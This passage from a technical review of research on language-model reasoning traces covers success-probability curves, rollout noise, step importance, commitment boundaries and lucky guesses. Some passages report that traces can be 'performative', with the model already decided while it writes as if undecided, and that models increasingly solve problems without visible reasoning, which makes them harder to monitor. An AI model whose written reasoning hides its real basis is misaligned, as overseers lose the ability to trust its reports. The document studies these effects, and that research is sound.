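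These step-by-step figures and the following benchmark are this reference's own calculations. Suppose the potential moves continuously, and let m be its highest value so far. From m, the chance that it falls by d before rising a further small amount ε is about ε/d. Among correct traces this chance is smaller by a factor of (m − d)/m, because a trace that has fallen to m − d is less likely to end correctly. Combining the chances of avoiding such a fall at every level up to 1 gives, for a start at v,

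P(fall of at least d | correct) = 1 − (1/v) × exp(−(1 − v)/d)

If the potential starts below d, it can't fall by d until it has climbed to d, so v = d in the formula. For a 30-point fall this gives 1 − (1/0.3) × exp(−0.7/0.3), or about 68%.

| Starting potential | Chance that a correct trace contains a 30-point fall |
|---|---|
| 30% or lower | 68% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 47% |
| 90% | 20% |

These figures are also upper limits, because no other pattern of movement that obeys the martingale rule produces tangents more often. A curve measured at only 20 points would show somewhat fewer tangents, since some falls begin and end between two points.

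The rate can also be zero when progress is gradual. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has an even chance of a gaffe in each of three weeks, his chance of winning starts at 12.5%. Each week without a gaffe doubles it, to 25%, 50% and then 100%, so an observer who looks only at winners sees steady progress. Similarly, if any slip in a long calculation made the final answer wrong, every correct trace would rise steadily, because every trace that fell would end in a wrong answer.

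A tangent rate therefore partly measures how a model's uncertainty resolves. It will be high if the model's chance of success rises and falls gradually and the model can recover from setbacks, and low if success depends on one decisive step or mistakes are sudden and final. The measured rates of 5% to 41% are well below the ceiling for hard problems, so they are not surprisingly high. A low rate isn't necessarily good, because a model that never recovers from a mistake would have no tangents in its correct traces.

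### Does a fall mean that the model abandoned a good answer?

Bachmann and colleagues suggest that some tangents come from overthinking, where a model finds the correct answer, discards it and explores a flawed alternative. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens on MATH-500. Every 512 tokens, they interrupted a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and asked for its answer. If the first correct answer in a trace came within 2,048 tokens, they sampled four continuations from that point. They chose these 379 points without looking at how the original traces ended.

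Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and most of the losses came from a few problems. In a test on 110 traces, stopping each trace at its best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, even though choosing that checkpoint requires knowing the correct answer. This is good evidence that small reasoning-trained models rarely abandon a correct answer on problems of this difficulty. It also suggests that most tangents have some other cause. However, the potential can fall long before a model states any answer, and AIME problems are harder than these.

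The same study shows why the potential and the current answer need separate measurements. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and adopt a wrong answer. When they asked for an answer immediately, it was correct only 32% of the time. When they let the model continue, it ended with the correct answer 94% of the time, almost as often as without the inserted sentence. The insertion made the immediate answer much worse but hardly changed the potential.

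The reverse can happen with averages over many traces. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished traces fell by about 8 points, because traces on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, leaving the harder problems behind. When Zhou and colleagues compared the same traces at successive checkpoints, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points, while the change in which traces remained accounted for a loss of 16.8. A curve that averages over different traces at each point therefore can't show whether reasoning makes answers worse.

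### How much of the movement is chance error?

A measured curve also moves by chance because each point is an estimate. A curve with 20 points has 19 gaps, and a chance fall can occur in any of them. The following table, also this reference's own calculation, shows how often a trace would break the 10-point rule for monotone traces if its true potential never changed and each point came from 128 rollouts.

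| True potential throughout | Measured fall of more than 10 points in a given gap | Such a fall somewhere along the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | about 70% |
| 30% or 70% | 4% | about 60% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.5% | about 9% |

Bachmann and colleagues' paper also gives 15 as the number of points per curve. With 15 points, about 60% of the flat traces at a potential of 50% would break the rule. The rule therefore penalises a model whose potential stays near 50% for a long time more than one whose potential stays near 0% or 100%. Using about 400 rollouts per point would reduce the failure rate at 50% to about 4%.

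Chance is far less likely to trigger the rules for insights and tangents. At 50%, a 40-point rise between neighbouring points is more than six standard errors, and chance would produce a 30-point fall in fewer than one flat trace in 5,000. Chance can still enlarge a real fall, because the rule for tangents picks out a high reading and a later low one. If the true potential were 60% for eight points and then 40% for eight more, the real fall would be 20 percentage points, but the fall from the highest reading to the lowest later one would reach 30 more often than not.

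The problem is worse with fewer rollouts. Du and colleagues used 50 per step, and calculate that comparing two neighbouring prefixes could then reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 392 rollouts per step. They also split each prefix's rollouts in half. Changes that a standard statistical test flagged in one half passed the same test in the other half only 10% to 36% of the time. They therefore use changepoint detection, which pools rollouts from neighbouring prefixes.

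In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the movement remains when there are enough rollouts. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions to two 8-billion-parameter models, one instruction-tuned and one reasoning-trained, and tracked the share of rollouts that ended in each answer, using about 1.8 billion tokens. With 20 rollouts per position, real changes were hard to tell from noise. With hundreds, the curves became smooth except at a few *forking points*, where the shares changed sharply, sometimes after a single token.

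The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of rollouts, as expected from independent sampling, so four times as many rollouts halved the error. Once the noise was small, the curves were nearly flat between the forking points. So most of the apparent volatility in a curve with few rollouts is noise, at least on questions like these.

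Bigelow and colleagues used this pattern to save computation by locating the forking points and averaging neighbouring estimates between them. With 30 rollouts at every fourth token, the method was as accurate as the raw estimates would have been with about 100. With 100 rollouts it gave no advantage, and around the largest forks it was slightly worse than the raw estimates.

The study used multiple-choice questions and rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, so it doesn't establish that AIME traces are equally smooth. In its main traces, the model always took the most likely token, while the rollouts used a temperature of 1. Because the main traces weren't random draws, the martingale rule doesn't apply to movement along them.

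Du and colleagues provide some evidence from mathematics, where they modelled each curve as flat stretches separated by jumps. The fit was not exact, as 11% to 15% of the stretches showed a significant trend, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But signs of a longer gradual climb or decline appeared in at most 13% of traces. If uncertainty mostly resolves in jumps, tangents should be less common than the 68% ceiling, as Bachmann and colleagues found.

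### Testing for predictable changes of belief

The martingale rule can also serve as a test of what a model writes. A rational person who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so nobody should be able to predict the direction in which their belief will change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply this to the confidence that models express. They fit a straight line to many pairs of beliefs:

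change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further while low ones rise less or fall, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall, or to rise less than low ones.

GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, the belief it expressed at each step. The tasks were forecasting events, judging opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task that used chain-of-thought reasoning. It averaged 0.04 on forecasting and 0.10 on the Reddit opinions. With a score of 0.10, a belief of 80% would on average change by 5 percentage points more in each step than a belief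 of 30%. On forecasting, setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions.

These results are compatible with the martingale rule for the potential. Over all of a model's traces, the true potential has a score of zero however badly the model reasons, because it is an average over what the model will actually do. Expressed confidence need not score zero, so a score above zero can indicate poor reasoning. But the score could also be above zero because the judge gives more extreme ratings to later text in a trace that only sounds more assertive. The judge's ratings correlated well with those of two people, at 0.88 and 0.72, but people may react to assertive writing in the same way.

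Random errors in the ratings have the opposite effect. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that a rating that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope below zero. In a simulation of a perfectly rational agent with noisy ratings, the score was −0.035 instead of zero. A correction that relates each change to the rating before the current one brought the score to 0.002. The random error in that earlier rating is independent of the errors in the current and next ratings. Independent random error therefore can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and has probably made them too low.

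The same error would distort a Martingale Score calculated from measured potentials. The potentials would seem to fall back after every rise, even if the true values did not. Using only correct traces would add another bias, because selecting for success makes low potentials rise the most.

### What a fair score would need

A fair comparison of how steadily two models progress should start with all of their traces, including the wrong ones. The expected sum of squared changes in the potential is then known in advance, because it depends only on the starting potential. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) calls this amount the "correct" volatility for rational beliefs. For the potential, any excess points to noise or mismatched settings. With 128 rollouts at each of 20 points, noise can raise the expected total by up to about 30%. Researchers can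 estimate this increase from the number of rollouts and subtract it.

Once the total is fixed, models can differ only in how the change is spread over the trace. One measure would be the largest single change as a share of the total. This would be close to 1 for a model that solves a problem in one leap and close to 0 for one that takes many small steps. The comparison should use problems on which the models start with similar potentials. It should also include measurements at points a fixed number of tokens apart, since a twentieth of a long trace contains more tokens than a twentieth of a short one.

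Researchers who count monotone traces should base the permitted fall on the size of the chance error. With 128 rollouts at each of 20 points along a trace, a tolerance that wrongly rejects only about one flat trace in 20 would be about 17 percentage points at a potential of 50%, and between 10 and 11 at 90%. Tangent rates need a similar adjustment for the starting potential, because the ceiling is 20% for a problem that starts at 90% but much higher for one that starts at 30%.

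## Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues found that models did poorly when asked to identify the important steps in other models' traces by reading the text, especially when the traces ended in the correct answer. The study used rollouts to measure how much each step mattered. It was testing the assumption, usually made by people who label traces, that a step's wording shows its role in the reasoning. For example, a reader might expect "Let me check that again" to matter more than a line of algebra.

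### Ways to measure the importance of a step

Du and colleagues measure the importance of a step by its advantage, here the change in the probability of a chosen outcome when the step is added. If 30 of 50 rollouts started just before the step reach the outcome, and 45 of 50 started just after it do, the estimated advantage is 30 percentage points.

If the chosen outcome is a correct answer, the advantage is the change in the potential. If the outcome is the answer that the original trace gave, right or wrong, the advantage is the change in stability, which Du and colleagues call the *self-advantage*. Suppose a trace ends in 12, but the correct answer is 15. One step raises the share of rollouts ending in 12 from 20% to 70% and lowers the share ending in 15 from 60% to 20%. Its self-advantage is +50 percentage points, and its advantage towards the correct answer is −40. Du and colleagues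 use self-advantage for most of their analysis because it is better for explaining why a model gave the answer it did.

Bogdan and colleagues had earlier proposed measures based on all the answers a model might give. They compare the distribution of answers before a sentence, P, with the distribution after it, R, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ R) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / R(y))

The sum is over every possible answer y. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

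| Measure | What the model does after the cut | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Continues reasoning | Probability of one chosen outcome |
| Forced-answer importance | Answers immediately | Distribution of all answers |
| Resampling importance | Continues reasoning | Distribution of all answers |
| Counterfactual importance | Continues reasoning | Distribution of all answers, against only those rollouts that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning |

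Which step scores as important depends heavily on whether the model must answer immediately or can continue reasoning. One of Bogdan and colleagues' problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Their model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. Suppose a model that has made this mistake decides to convert the number to decimal, then calculates that it is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. If it had to answer right after deciding to convert the number, it would probably still say 20, so the calculation gets the higher forced-answer importance. The decision scores higher with rollouts, because a model that has decided to convert the number will usually finish the calculation correctly.

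Bogdan and colleagues found this pattern in 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The traces came from ten MATH problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, while planning and "uncertainty management", which includes backtracking, had the highest counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues call the most influential sentences *thought anchors*.

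They also looked inside the model and found that, as it wrote, it drew most on earlier sentences that involved planning, uncertainty management or self-checking. This broadly supports the results from rollouts. But the correlation between the two methods was only about 0.2 for individual sentences, so the two often differed on which sentences mattered.

Du and colleagues object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a step moves the model towards an answer or away from it. It can also be large when only irrelevant answers swap probabilities. Suppose the correct answer stays at 50% while one wrong answer falls from 40% to 10% and another rises from 10% to 40%. The divergence is 0.42, but the advantage towards the correct answer is zero. A switch between wrong answers is still useful to detect for some purposes. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* reports that traces with the same final answer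 and similar levels of uncertainty can reach that answer by quite different routes, which a single probability would not show.

Counterfactual importance is also hard to measure when a model nearly always writes the same thing at some point, because few rollouts contain a different sentence to compare it with. Even when a rollout leaves the idea out, the model may bring it up later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the original with rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

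### A necessary step can have zero advantage

Du and colleagues illustrate the limits of advantage with the logical expression "(A and B) or C", where A and B are true and C is false. A model first works out that "A and B" is true, then that "true or false" is true. The first step is logically necessary, because a model that wrongly evaluated "A and B" as false would get the wrong final answer. But a capable model gets the expression right every time, so its chance of success is 100% both before and after the step, and the step's advantage is zero.

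Zero advantage, like a flat stretch in the potential, does not mean that the model could have skipped the step. Advantage also depends on which model writes the rollouts, so even an ideal reader probably couldn't determine it for every step from the text alone. The reader would need to know what that model would have written instead and how often it would have recovered from a mistake.

### Which steps mattered on mathematics problems

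Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 23, and AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempted each problem ten times with long thinking switched off, producing 1,800 traces per model. The smallest model also attempted three of the benchmarks with thinking on. Du and colleagues split the traces at blank lines and ran 50 rollouts from every prefix.

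The changepoint algorithm pools rollouts from neighbouring prefixes by finding the jumps that best explain the results, with a penalty for each extra jump to avoid fitting noise. A flat stretch of 25 steps combines 1,250 rollouts, so even a fairly small difference between two long stretches is detectable.

To count as *consequential*, a step then has to pass two tests. There must be at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 10 percentage points in either direction, and the data must be precise enough to locate the jump at one particular step. Across the models, the algorithm proposed 17,310 jumps in self-advantage, of which 10,061 passed the first test and 7,563 passed both. The typical jump that passed both was about 31 points. When Du and colleagues selected steps using half the rollouts, 97–99% of those steps passed again on the other half.

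Consequential steps made up only 1.8% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote on five of the benchmarks and 2.3% on AMC 23, and they were even rarer with thinking on. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because in simulations the method detected 96% of 30-point jumps but only about half of 15-point jumps. The method can also attribute a gradual rise to a single step, though few of the real curves looked gradual. Even if it missed half of the consequential steps, more than nine in ten steps would still have little effect on their own.

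Traces on harder problems were also more likely to contain a consequential step. Nearly every AIME trace had at least one, while many GSM8K and MATH-500 traces had none. We would expect this if the models could already solve most of the easier problems reliably.

Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort the steps of Qwen3-1.7B's traces into types similar to those used by Bogdan and colleagues. In correct traces, the steps that were most often consequential were uncertainty management and self-checking with thinking off, and calculation and uncertainty management with thinking on. In incorrect traces, stating the final answer was most often consequential in both modes, which suggests that the model often settled on a wrong answer only as it wrote it down.

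The geometry solution mentioned earlier is the clearest case against judging a step's importance from its text. It contains two similar announcements of a possible error, and only the second had an effect. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have made an error "in the problem setup". At step 305, it wrote that the error might be "in the coordinate assignment for point A", and found that it had given one point the wrong sign.

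Du and colleagues say the two steps can't be told apart from the text alone. That is a slight exaggeration, because step 305 names a particular thing to check and step 220 does not. A careful reader might reasonably guess that the specific suggestion was more likely to help. But specific suggestions can also be wrong, so one pair of steps can't show how well readers can generally tell which steps matter.

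### The judge test

Du and colleagues tested four models as judges: Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3.6-27B. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and had to estimate the step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

They also fine-tuned the same four models as *critics*, using the rollout results to train each critic to predict, after each step, the chance of reaching the trace's final answer. The predicted advantage was the difference between a critic's predictions for neighbouring prefixes. They trained the critics on traces from five of the benchmarks and tested them on held-out traces from those five and from AMC 23.

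Du and colleagues rank the steps by predicted importance and measure the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). *Precision* is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and *recall* is the share of consequential steps that are selected. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as more steps are selected from the top of the ranking down. Accuracy would be a poor score here because a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time.

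Suppose that 2 of 100 steps are consequential and a judge ranks them first and tenth. Precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/10 at the tenth, so the score is their average, 0.6. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random ranking would usually score close to 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

Even a perfect judge could not score 1 in this test, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To estimate the best realistic score, Du and colleagues used half of the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half. The resulting score, called the *noise ceiling*, was about 0.6.

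| Predictor, on traces from the five training benchmarks | Score, incorrect traces | Score, correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Without fine-tuning, the best judge scored 0.065 on correct and incorrect traces combined, about a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge scored 0.021, close to chance. Asking a judge for the probability of success before and after a step, and taking the difference, gave results close to chance at every judge size.

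The fine-tuned critics reached about half the ceiling on incorrect traces, but only 10–20% of it on correct ones. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest in incorrect traces, 55–60% were consequential, which is about the ceiling. In correct traces, only 8–16% of the top 0.5% were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%. Du and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the experiment with traces from the 8-billion-parameter model.

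This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find "aha moments" by reading, because the important steps in a correct trace are the ones where the model works out the solution. The critics did better on incorrect traces, but many of the important steps there simply state the wrong answer, which is easy to spot. When the critics instead had to find the steps that changed the chance of a *correct* answer, they no longer did relatively better on incorrect traces. They had probably learned to recognise where a model commits to its wrong answer more than where its reasoning fails.

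The test does not prove that the text lacks the information. The critics were trained on five sets of only 30 problems, and none of the judges was among the strongest models available. The untrained judges also improved with size, from 0.021 to 0.065, so a much stronger judge might do better. But larger critics did little better than small ones after the same training. If the main obstacle were understanding the mathematics, we would expect size to help the critics more. Judging may instead require information about how the model that wrote the trace tends to behave, which even an excellent mathematician could not get from a single solution.

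### A hint that settles the answer

Advantage can also show when a model has effectively decided on an answer before it starts to reason. To test whether a trace reveals the real basis for an answer, researchers often put a hint in the question. If the model follows the hint but its trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out something important. This test gives only a yes-or-no result for the whole trace, and a trace can pass just by mentioning the hint.

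Du and colleagues ran the test on 100 online posts whose authors asked whether they had been in the wrong, and whose readers had overwhelmingly answered yes. In one version of each prompt, they added a hint that an expert thought the author was *not* in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, said the author was not in the wrong 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it.

A consequential step appeared in 58% of the responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In one example, the model considered both sides at length and mentioned the expert, but nearly every rollout from every prefix ended in the same answer because the hint had already determined it.

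The hint had the same effect on the 37 posts where the model agreed with the expert with or without it, so the fall in consequential steps did not come only from cases in which the model changed its answer. But when a model is almost certain to give one answer, no step can make that answer much more likely. The result shows that the hint determined the answer, but the model might still have needed some of the steps to produce it, as with the logical expression. The experiment also used only one small model and one hint, and it included no mathematics.

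### Answers that the model reaches before the text says so

An answer can be settled in two senses. The outcome is settled if nearly all rollouts would end in the same answer, even if the model still has to work it out. The answer is *available* if the model could give it immediately. If a model always gets a long sum right, the outcome is settled from the first word, but the answer may not be available until the last line.

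Boppana and colleagues used their probe to study availability in DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. At each point in a trace, they also prompted the model to answer immediately, and used another model as a monitor to check whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge that mostly requires recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor. On GPQA's harder science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.44 and 0.23. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided.

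Their counts only partly support their conclusion that visible revisions reflect real uncertainty. In the MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps were backtracking, realisations or reconsiderations, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. Such steps are more common when the model is uncertain, but a reader can't infer from one that the model was undecided.

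The most detailed evidence for mathematics comes from *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, in which Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning-trained models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, and logic and science questions. They cut each trace after every sentence and recorded the model's immediate answer and its confidence in that answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that raised confidence most. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on MATH-500, the rise at this boundary was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest rise in the trace.

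The boundary usually came well before the end of the trace. Across the benchmarks, GPT-OSS reached it after 43–68% of the tokens, and Google's Gemma 4 after only 13–23%. The models went on hedging and rechecking afterwards, but their immediate answers hardly changed. In many traces, the model was temporarily confident in other answers before the boundary. GPT-OSS's MATH-500 traces were more than twice as long when they contained such a temporary answer as when they went straight to the final one. The same expression of doubt may therefore accompany a change of answer early in a trace but not later.

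Scalena and colleagues also altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's AIME traces and had the model answer again. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. But the comparison was uneven, because the model still had all the earlier reasoning intact when the later numbers were altered. When they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover.

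Scalena and colleagues also selected traces in a way that made a clear boundary more likely. They dropped traces in which the model could answer correctly without any reasoning, and those in which its confidence rose by less than 50 points overall. Every remaining trace therefore contained a large rise in confidence, though not necessarily in one sentence. The results are good evidence that the answer often becomes available suddenly in traces where reasoning helps, but they don't show how often this happens across all traces.

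Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, seem to find the opposite. They gave five reasoning-trained models multiple-choice questions with increasing shares of the models' own traces, and asked for an immediate answer after each tenth. Accuracy rose along most of the trace, usually fastest in the last 40%. On GPQA, accuracy was 31–42% with no trace and 49–73% with the full trace.

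The two results are compatible because an average can rise gradually even if every trace jumps. If ten traces each go from 0% to 100% at a different tenth of their length, their average rises 10 points with each tenth. A smooth curve over many problems is therefore weak evidence of how the model solves any one of them.

Ballon and colleagues also tested whether the content of the trace caused the improvement. Complete traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points compared with no trace. Random text of the same length changed it by between −4 and +4 points, and a trace from a different question by between −18 and +3. The original words in random order raised it by at most 11 points. So even if many single steps have no measurable effect, the trace as a whole contains information that the model uses.

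Another of their experiments supports Zhou and colleagues' finding that a model can answer wrongly when interrupted and still be likely to succeed if it continues. They took cases where one model would have answered wrongly and gave the first fifth of its trace to a second, usually stronger model. On GPQA, the second model was right 21–34% of the time if it had to answer at once, but 43–68% if it could continue reasoning.

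There is also direct evidence against models committing to an answer very early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that the model could already give the correct answer after its first step in fewer than 5% of eventually correct attempts. It also finds that a model reading a finished trace tends to copy any answer stated there instead of following the reasoning again. Experiments that alter a finished trace may therefore underestimate how much the intermediate steps mattered while the model was writing it. Wrong answers also tend to develop during the reasoning. Du and colleagues found that, with thinking off, only 1–3% of incorrect traces favoured their wrong answer from beginning to end.

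A model's internal activity may be a better guide to which steps matter than the text is. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to recognise when the model had reached its final answer. For GPT-OSS, the probe signalled too early in only 6% of traces, and it usually signalled slightly after that point. Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues found in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* that a probe's readings over a whole trace predicted a model's behaviour better than a single reading did. Internal activity associated with the answer also seems to affect it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed that part of the activity from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which changed whether the model answered correctly in up to 23% of MATH-500 cases.

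*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This also limits all measurements based on traces, including rollouts.

### What labels can still show

Researchers who label behaviours can reply that they never claimed to predict the effect of a single step. Gandhi and colleagues argue that checking and backtracking are useful habits, and a habit can be useful even if most instances achieve nothing. Suppose each check independently has a 2% chance of rescuing a failing attempt. A model that writes 20 checks per attempt will then rescue about a third of its failing attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), but a reader who picked out any one check as decisive would almost always be wrong.

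Advantage also measures habits poorly, because it compares a step with what the same model would usually have done. If a model always checks its answer before finishing, deciding to check has an advantage of zero, since the rollouts from the previous prefix contain the same check. The model might still do much worse without the habit. To find out, researchers have to change the habit, as Gandhi and colleagues did by priming models with examples of it.

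Rollout results give the labels some support. Bogdan et al. and Du et al. used different models, problems and measures, and both found that expressions of doubt and changes of direction were among the most influential types of step. Knowing a step's type therefore makes it easier to guess whether the step matters, though in the judge test even the full text left much of the variation unexplained.

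Reliable labels may also not show how the steps depend on one another. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how each step in a trace relates to earlier ones, for example by checking a result or drawing a conclusion from it. Annotators agreed closely on 31 traces, and software then labelled another 1,260. But the relationships in the text did not match the influence between steps that the researchers measured inside the model.

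The reply from habits therefore works for claims about how a model tends to reason, or how training changes the mix of behaviours. It does not help people who use a judge to score each step, whether to diagnose a particular failure or to decide which steps training should reward. They need to know whether a given step, such as a check, made a difference in its trace, and the judges and critics could rarely identify such steps in correct solutions.

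## Is a sudden jump an insight, a guess or a matter of budget?

Rollouts can show where a model's chance of success suddenly rises, but not why. The model may have found an idea that most attempts miss, or it may have guessed the answer. In some experiments, the chance rises because the remaining work has become short enough to fit within the token limit. An idea should also help other models, a guess shouldn't count as a solution, and a jump caused by the token limit would disappear with a higher limit.

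### Passing an idea to another model

Some problems become easy once a person knows the trick. A 1989 AIME problem asks for the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. Multiplying everything out by hand is tedious, but the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

gives the answer, 869, almost at once. Bachmann and colleagues use this example to argue that if language models depend on ideas in the same way, a weak model should improve when it receives part of a stronger model's reasoning.

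In one test, Qwen3-0.6B continued partial traces from Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. In another, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B continued partial solutions from Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024, taken from the tidy summaries it wrote after its long thinking. In both tests, the first 20% of the text was enough for a clear gain, and the weaker models solved problems they had previously failed. Traces from both Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B helped Qwen3-0.6B, but those from Qwen3-32B helped more.

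The early part of a strong solution therefore contains something that other models can use. It is less clear whether this is an insight, because the results are averages over a whole benchmark and don't show whether accuracy jumped where the key idea appeared. The two tests also differ in what the first 20% contains. In a long trace it may be mostly exploration, whereas Qwen3-235B wrote the summary after reaching its answer and could put the decisive step near the beginning.

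The prefix might also have given away part of the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tested for this on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. They divided traces from three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models increasingly long prefixes of each trace. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also recorded where the correct number first appeared in each trace.

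Given the complete trace, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger ones on average. That is a large gain for Qwen3-0.6B, which solved only 16% of the problems unaided, but copying could explain it. When the models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came once the correct number was in the prefix, whereas 88% came before it appeared when they could continue reasoning.

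The second figure suggests that partial traces do more than leak answers, though it overstates their effect. The weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of the problems without help, so some of the early successes must come from those problems. If those problems were excluded, about three quarters of first successes would still come before the answer appeared, according to a rough calculation from the models' unaided scores. The figure is also inflated because each longer prefix gave the model another chance to succeed.

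The search for the correct number can also miss a nearly complete answer. Many AIME problems ask for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms. A trace that has reached 7/25 only has to add 7 and 25, but the search would not find the answer, 32. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore make simple copying an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, but they do not show whether the gain comes from a new idea or a useful intermediate result. Extra length is also an unlikely explanation, since Ballon and colleagues found that random text of the same length hardly helped.

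### Late spikes and lucky guesses

Late spikes, in which the potential stays below 5% until the very end, often look like guesses. In one example from Bachmann and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B writes a long passage that looks relevant but makes no progress. It then gives the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that its reasoning does not support this number. A trace from Qwen2.5-1.5B also ends in a correct answer of 80 that is unrelated to the calculations before it.

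Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the models have learned that answers to such problems are usually whole numbers. This can't be the full explanation, because AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right only once in a thousand attempts. Even if all 3,840 attempts at AIME 2024 ended in random guesses, only about four would be correct. Late spikes made up 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces on that benchmark and 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's. The guesses are probably informed, for instance by numbers in the question or by a rough estimate of the answer's size.

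Guesses have little effect on a model's average accuracy but can greatly inflate pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* acknowledges this problem, though it relies on pass@k to measure what models can solve. A program that chose AIME answers at random would have a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%:

1 − 0.999¹²⁸ ≈ 0.12 and 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

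Bachmann and colleagues corrected for guessing by not counting traces with a late spike as successes. If a model solves 12 of 30 problems at least once in 128 attempts, but every correct trace on five of them has a late spike, its pass@128 falls from 40% to 23%. On AIME 2025, the correction considerably lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a different correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each attempt, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They calculated the score in the usual way and called it CoT-pass@k.

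The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a reasoning-trained version of itself on ordinary pass@k as k increased, but the reasoning-trained version stayed ahead on the corrected score for AIME 2024 and 2025, even at k = 1,024. Wen and colleagues read the base model's solutions themselves and found many correct answers with flawed reasoning.

The two corrections remove different traces, because a judge can reject a solution with a gap in its logic even if the potential rose steadily, while the rule for late spikes does not depend on the logic. The judge's mistakes matter more as k grows, since one wrongly approved solution is enough to count a problem as solved. Wen and colleagues reduced this risk by having the judge check each solution several times and reporting results both for solutions that passed every check and for those that passed at least one.

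Multiple-choice tests need a higher threshold because guesses often succeed. Bachmann and colleagues raised the limit to 25% for GPQA, but the rule would still miss about half of the blind guesses. A guesser's true potential is also about 25%, so an estimate from 128 rollouts is about as likely to land above the limit as below it. Models can also do better than chance without reasoning, as the ones Ballon and colleagues tested did.

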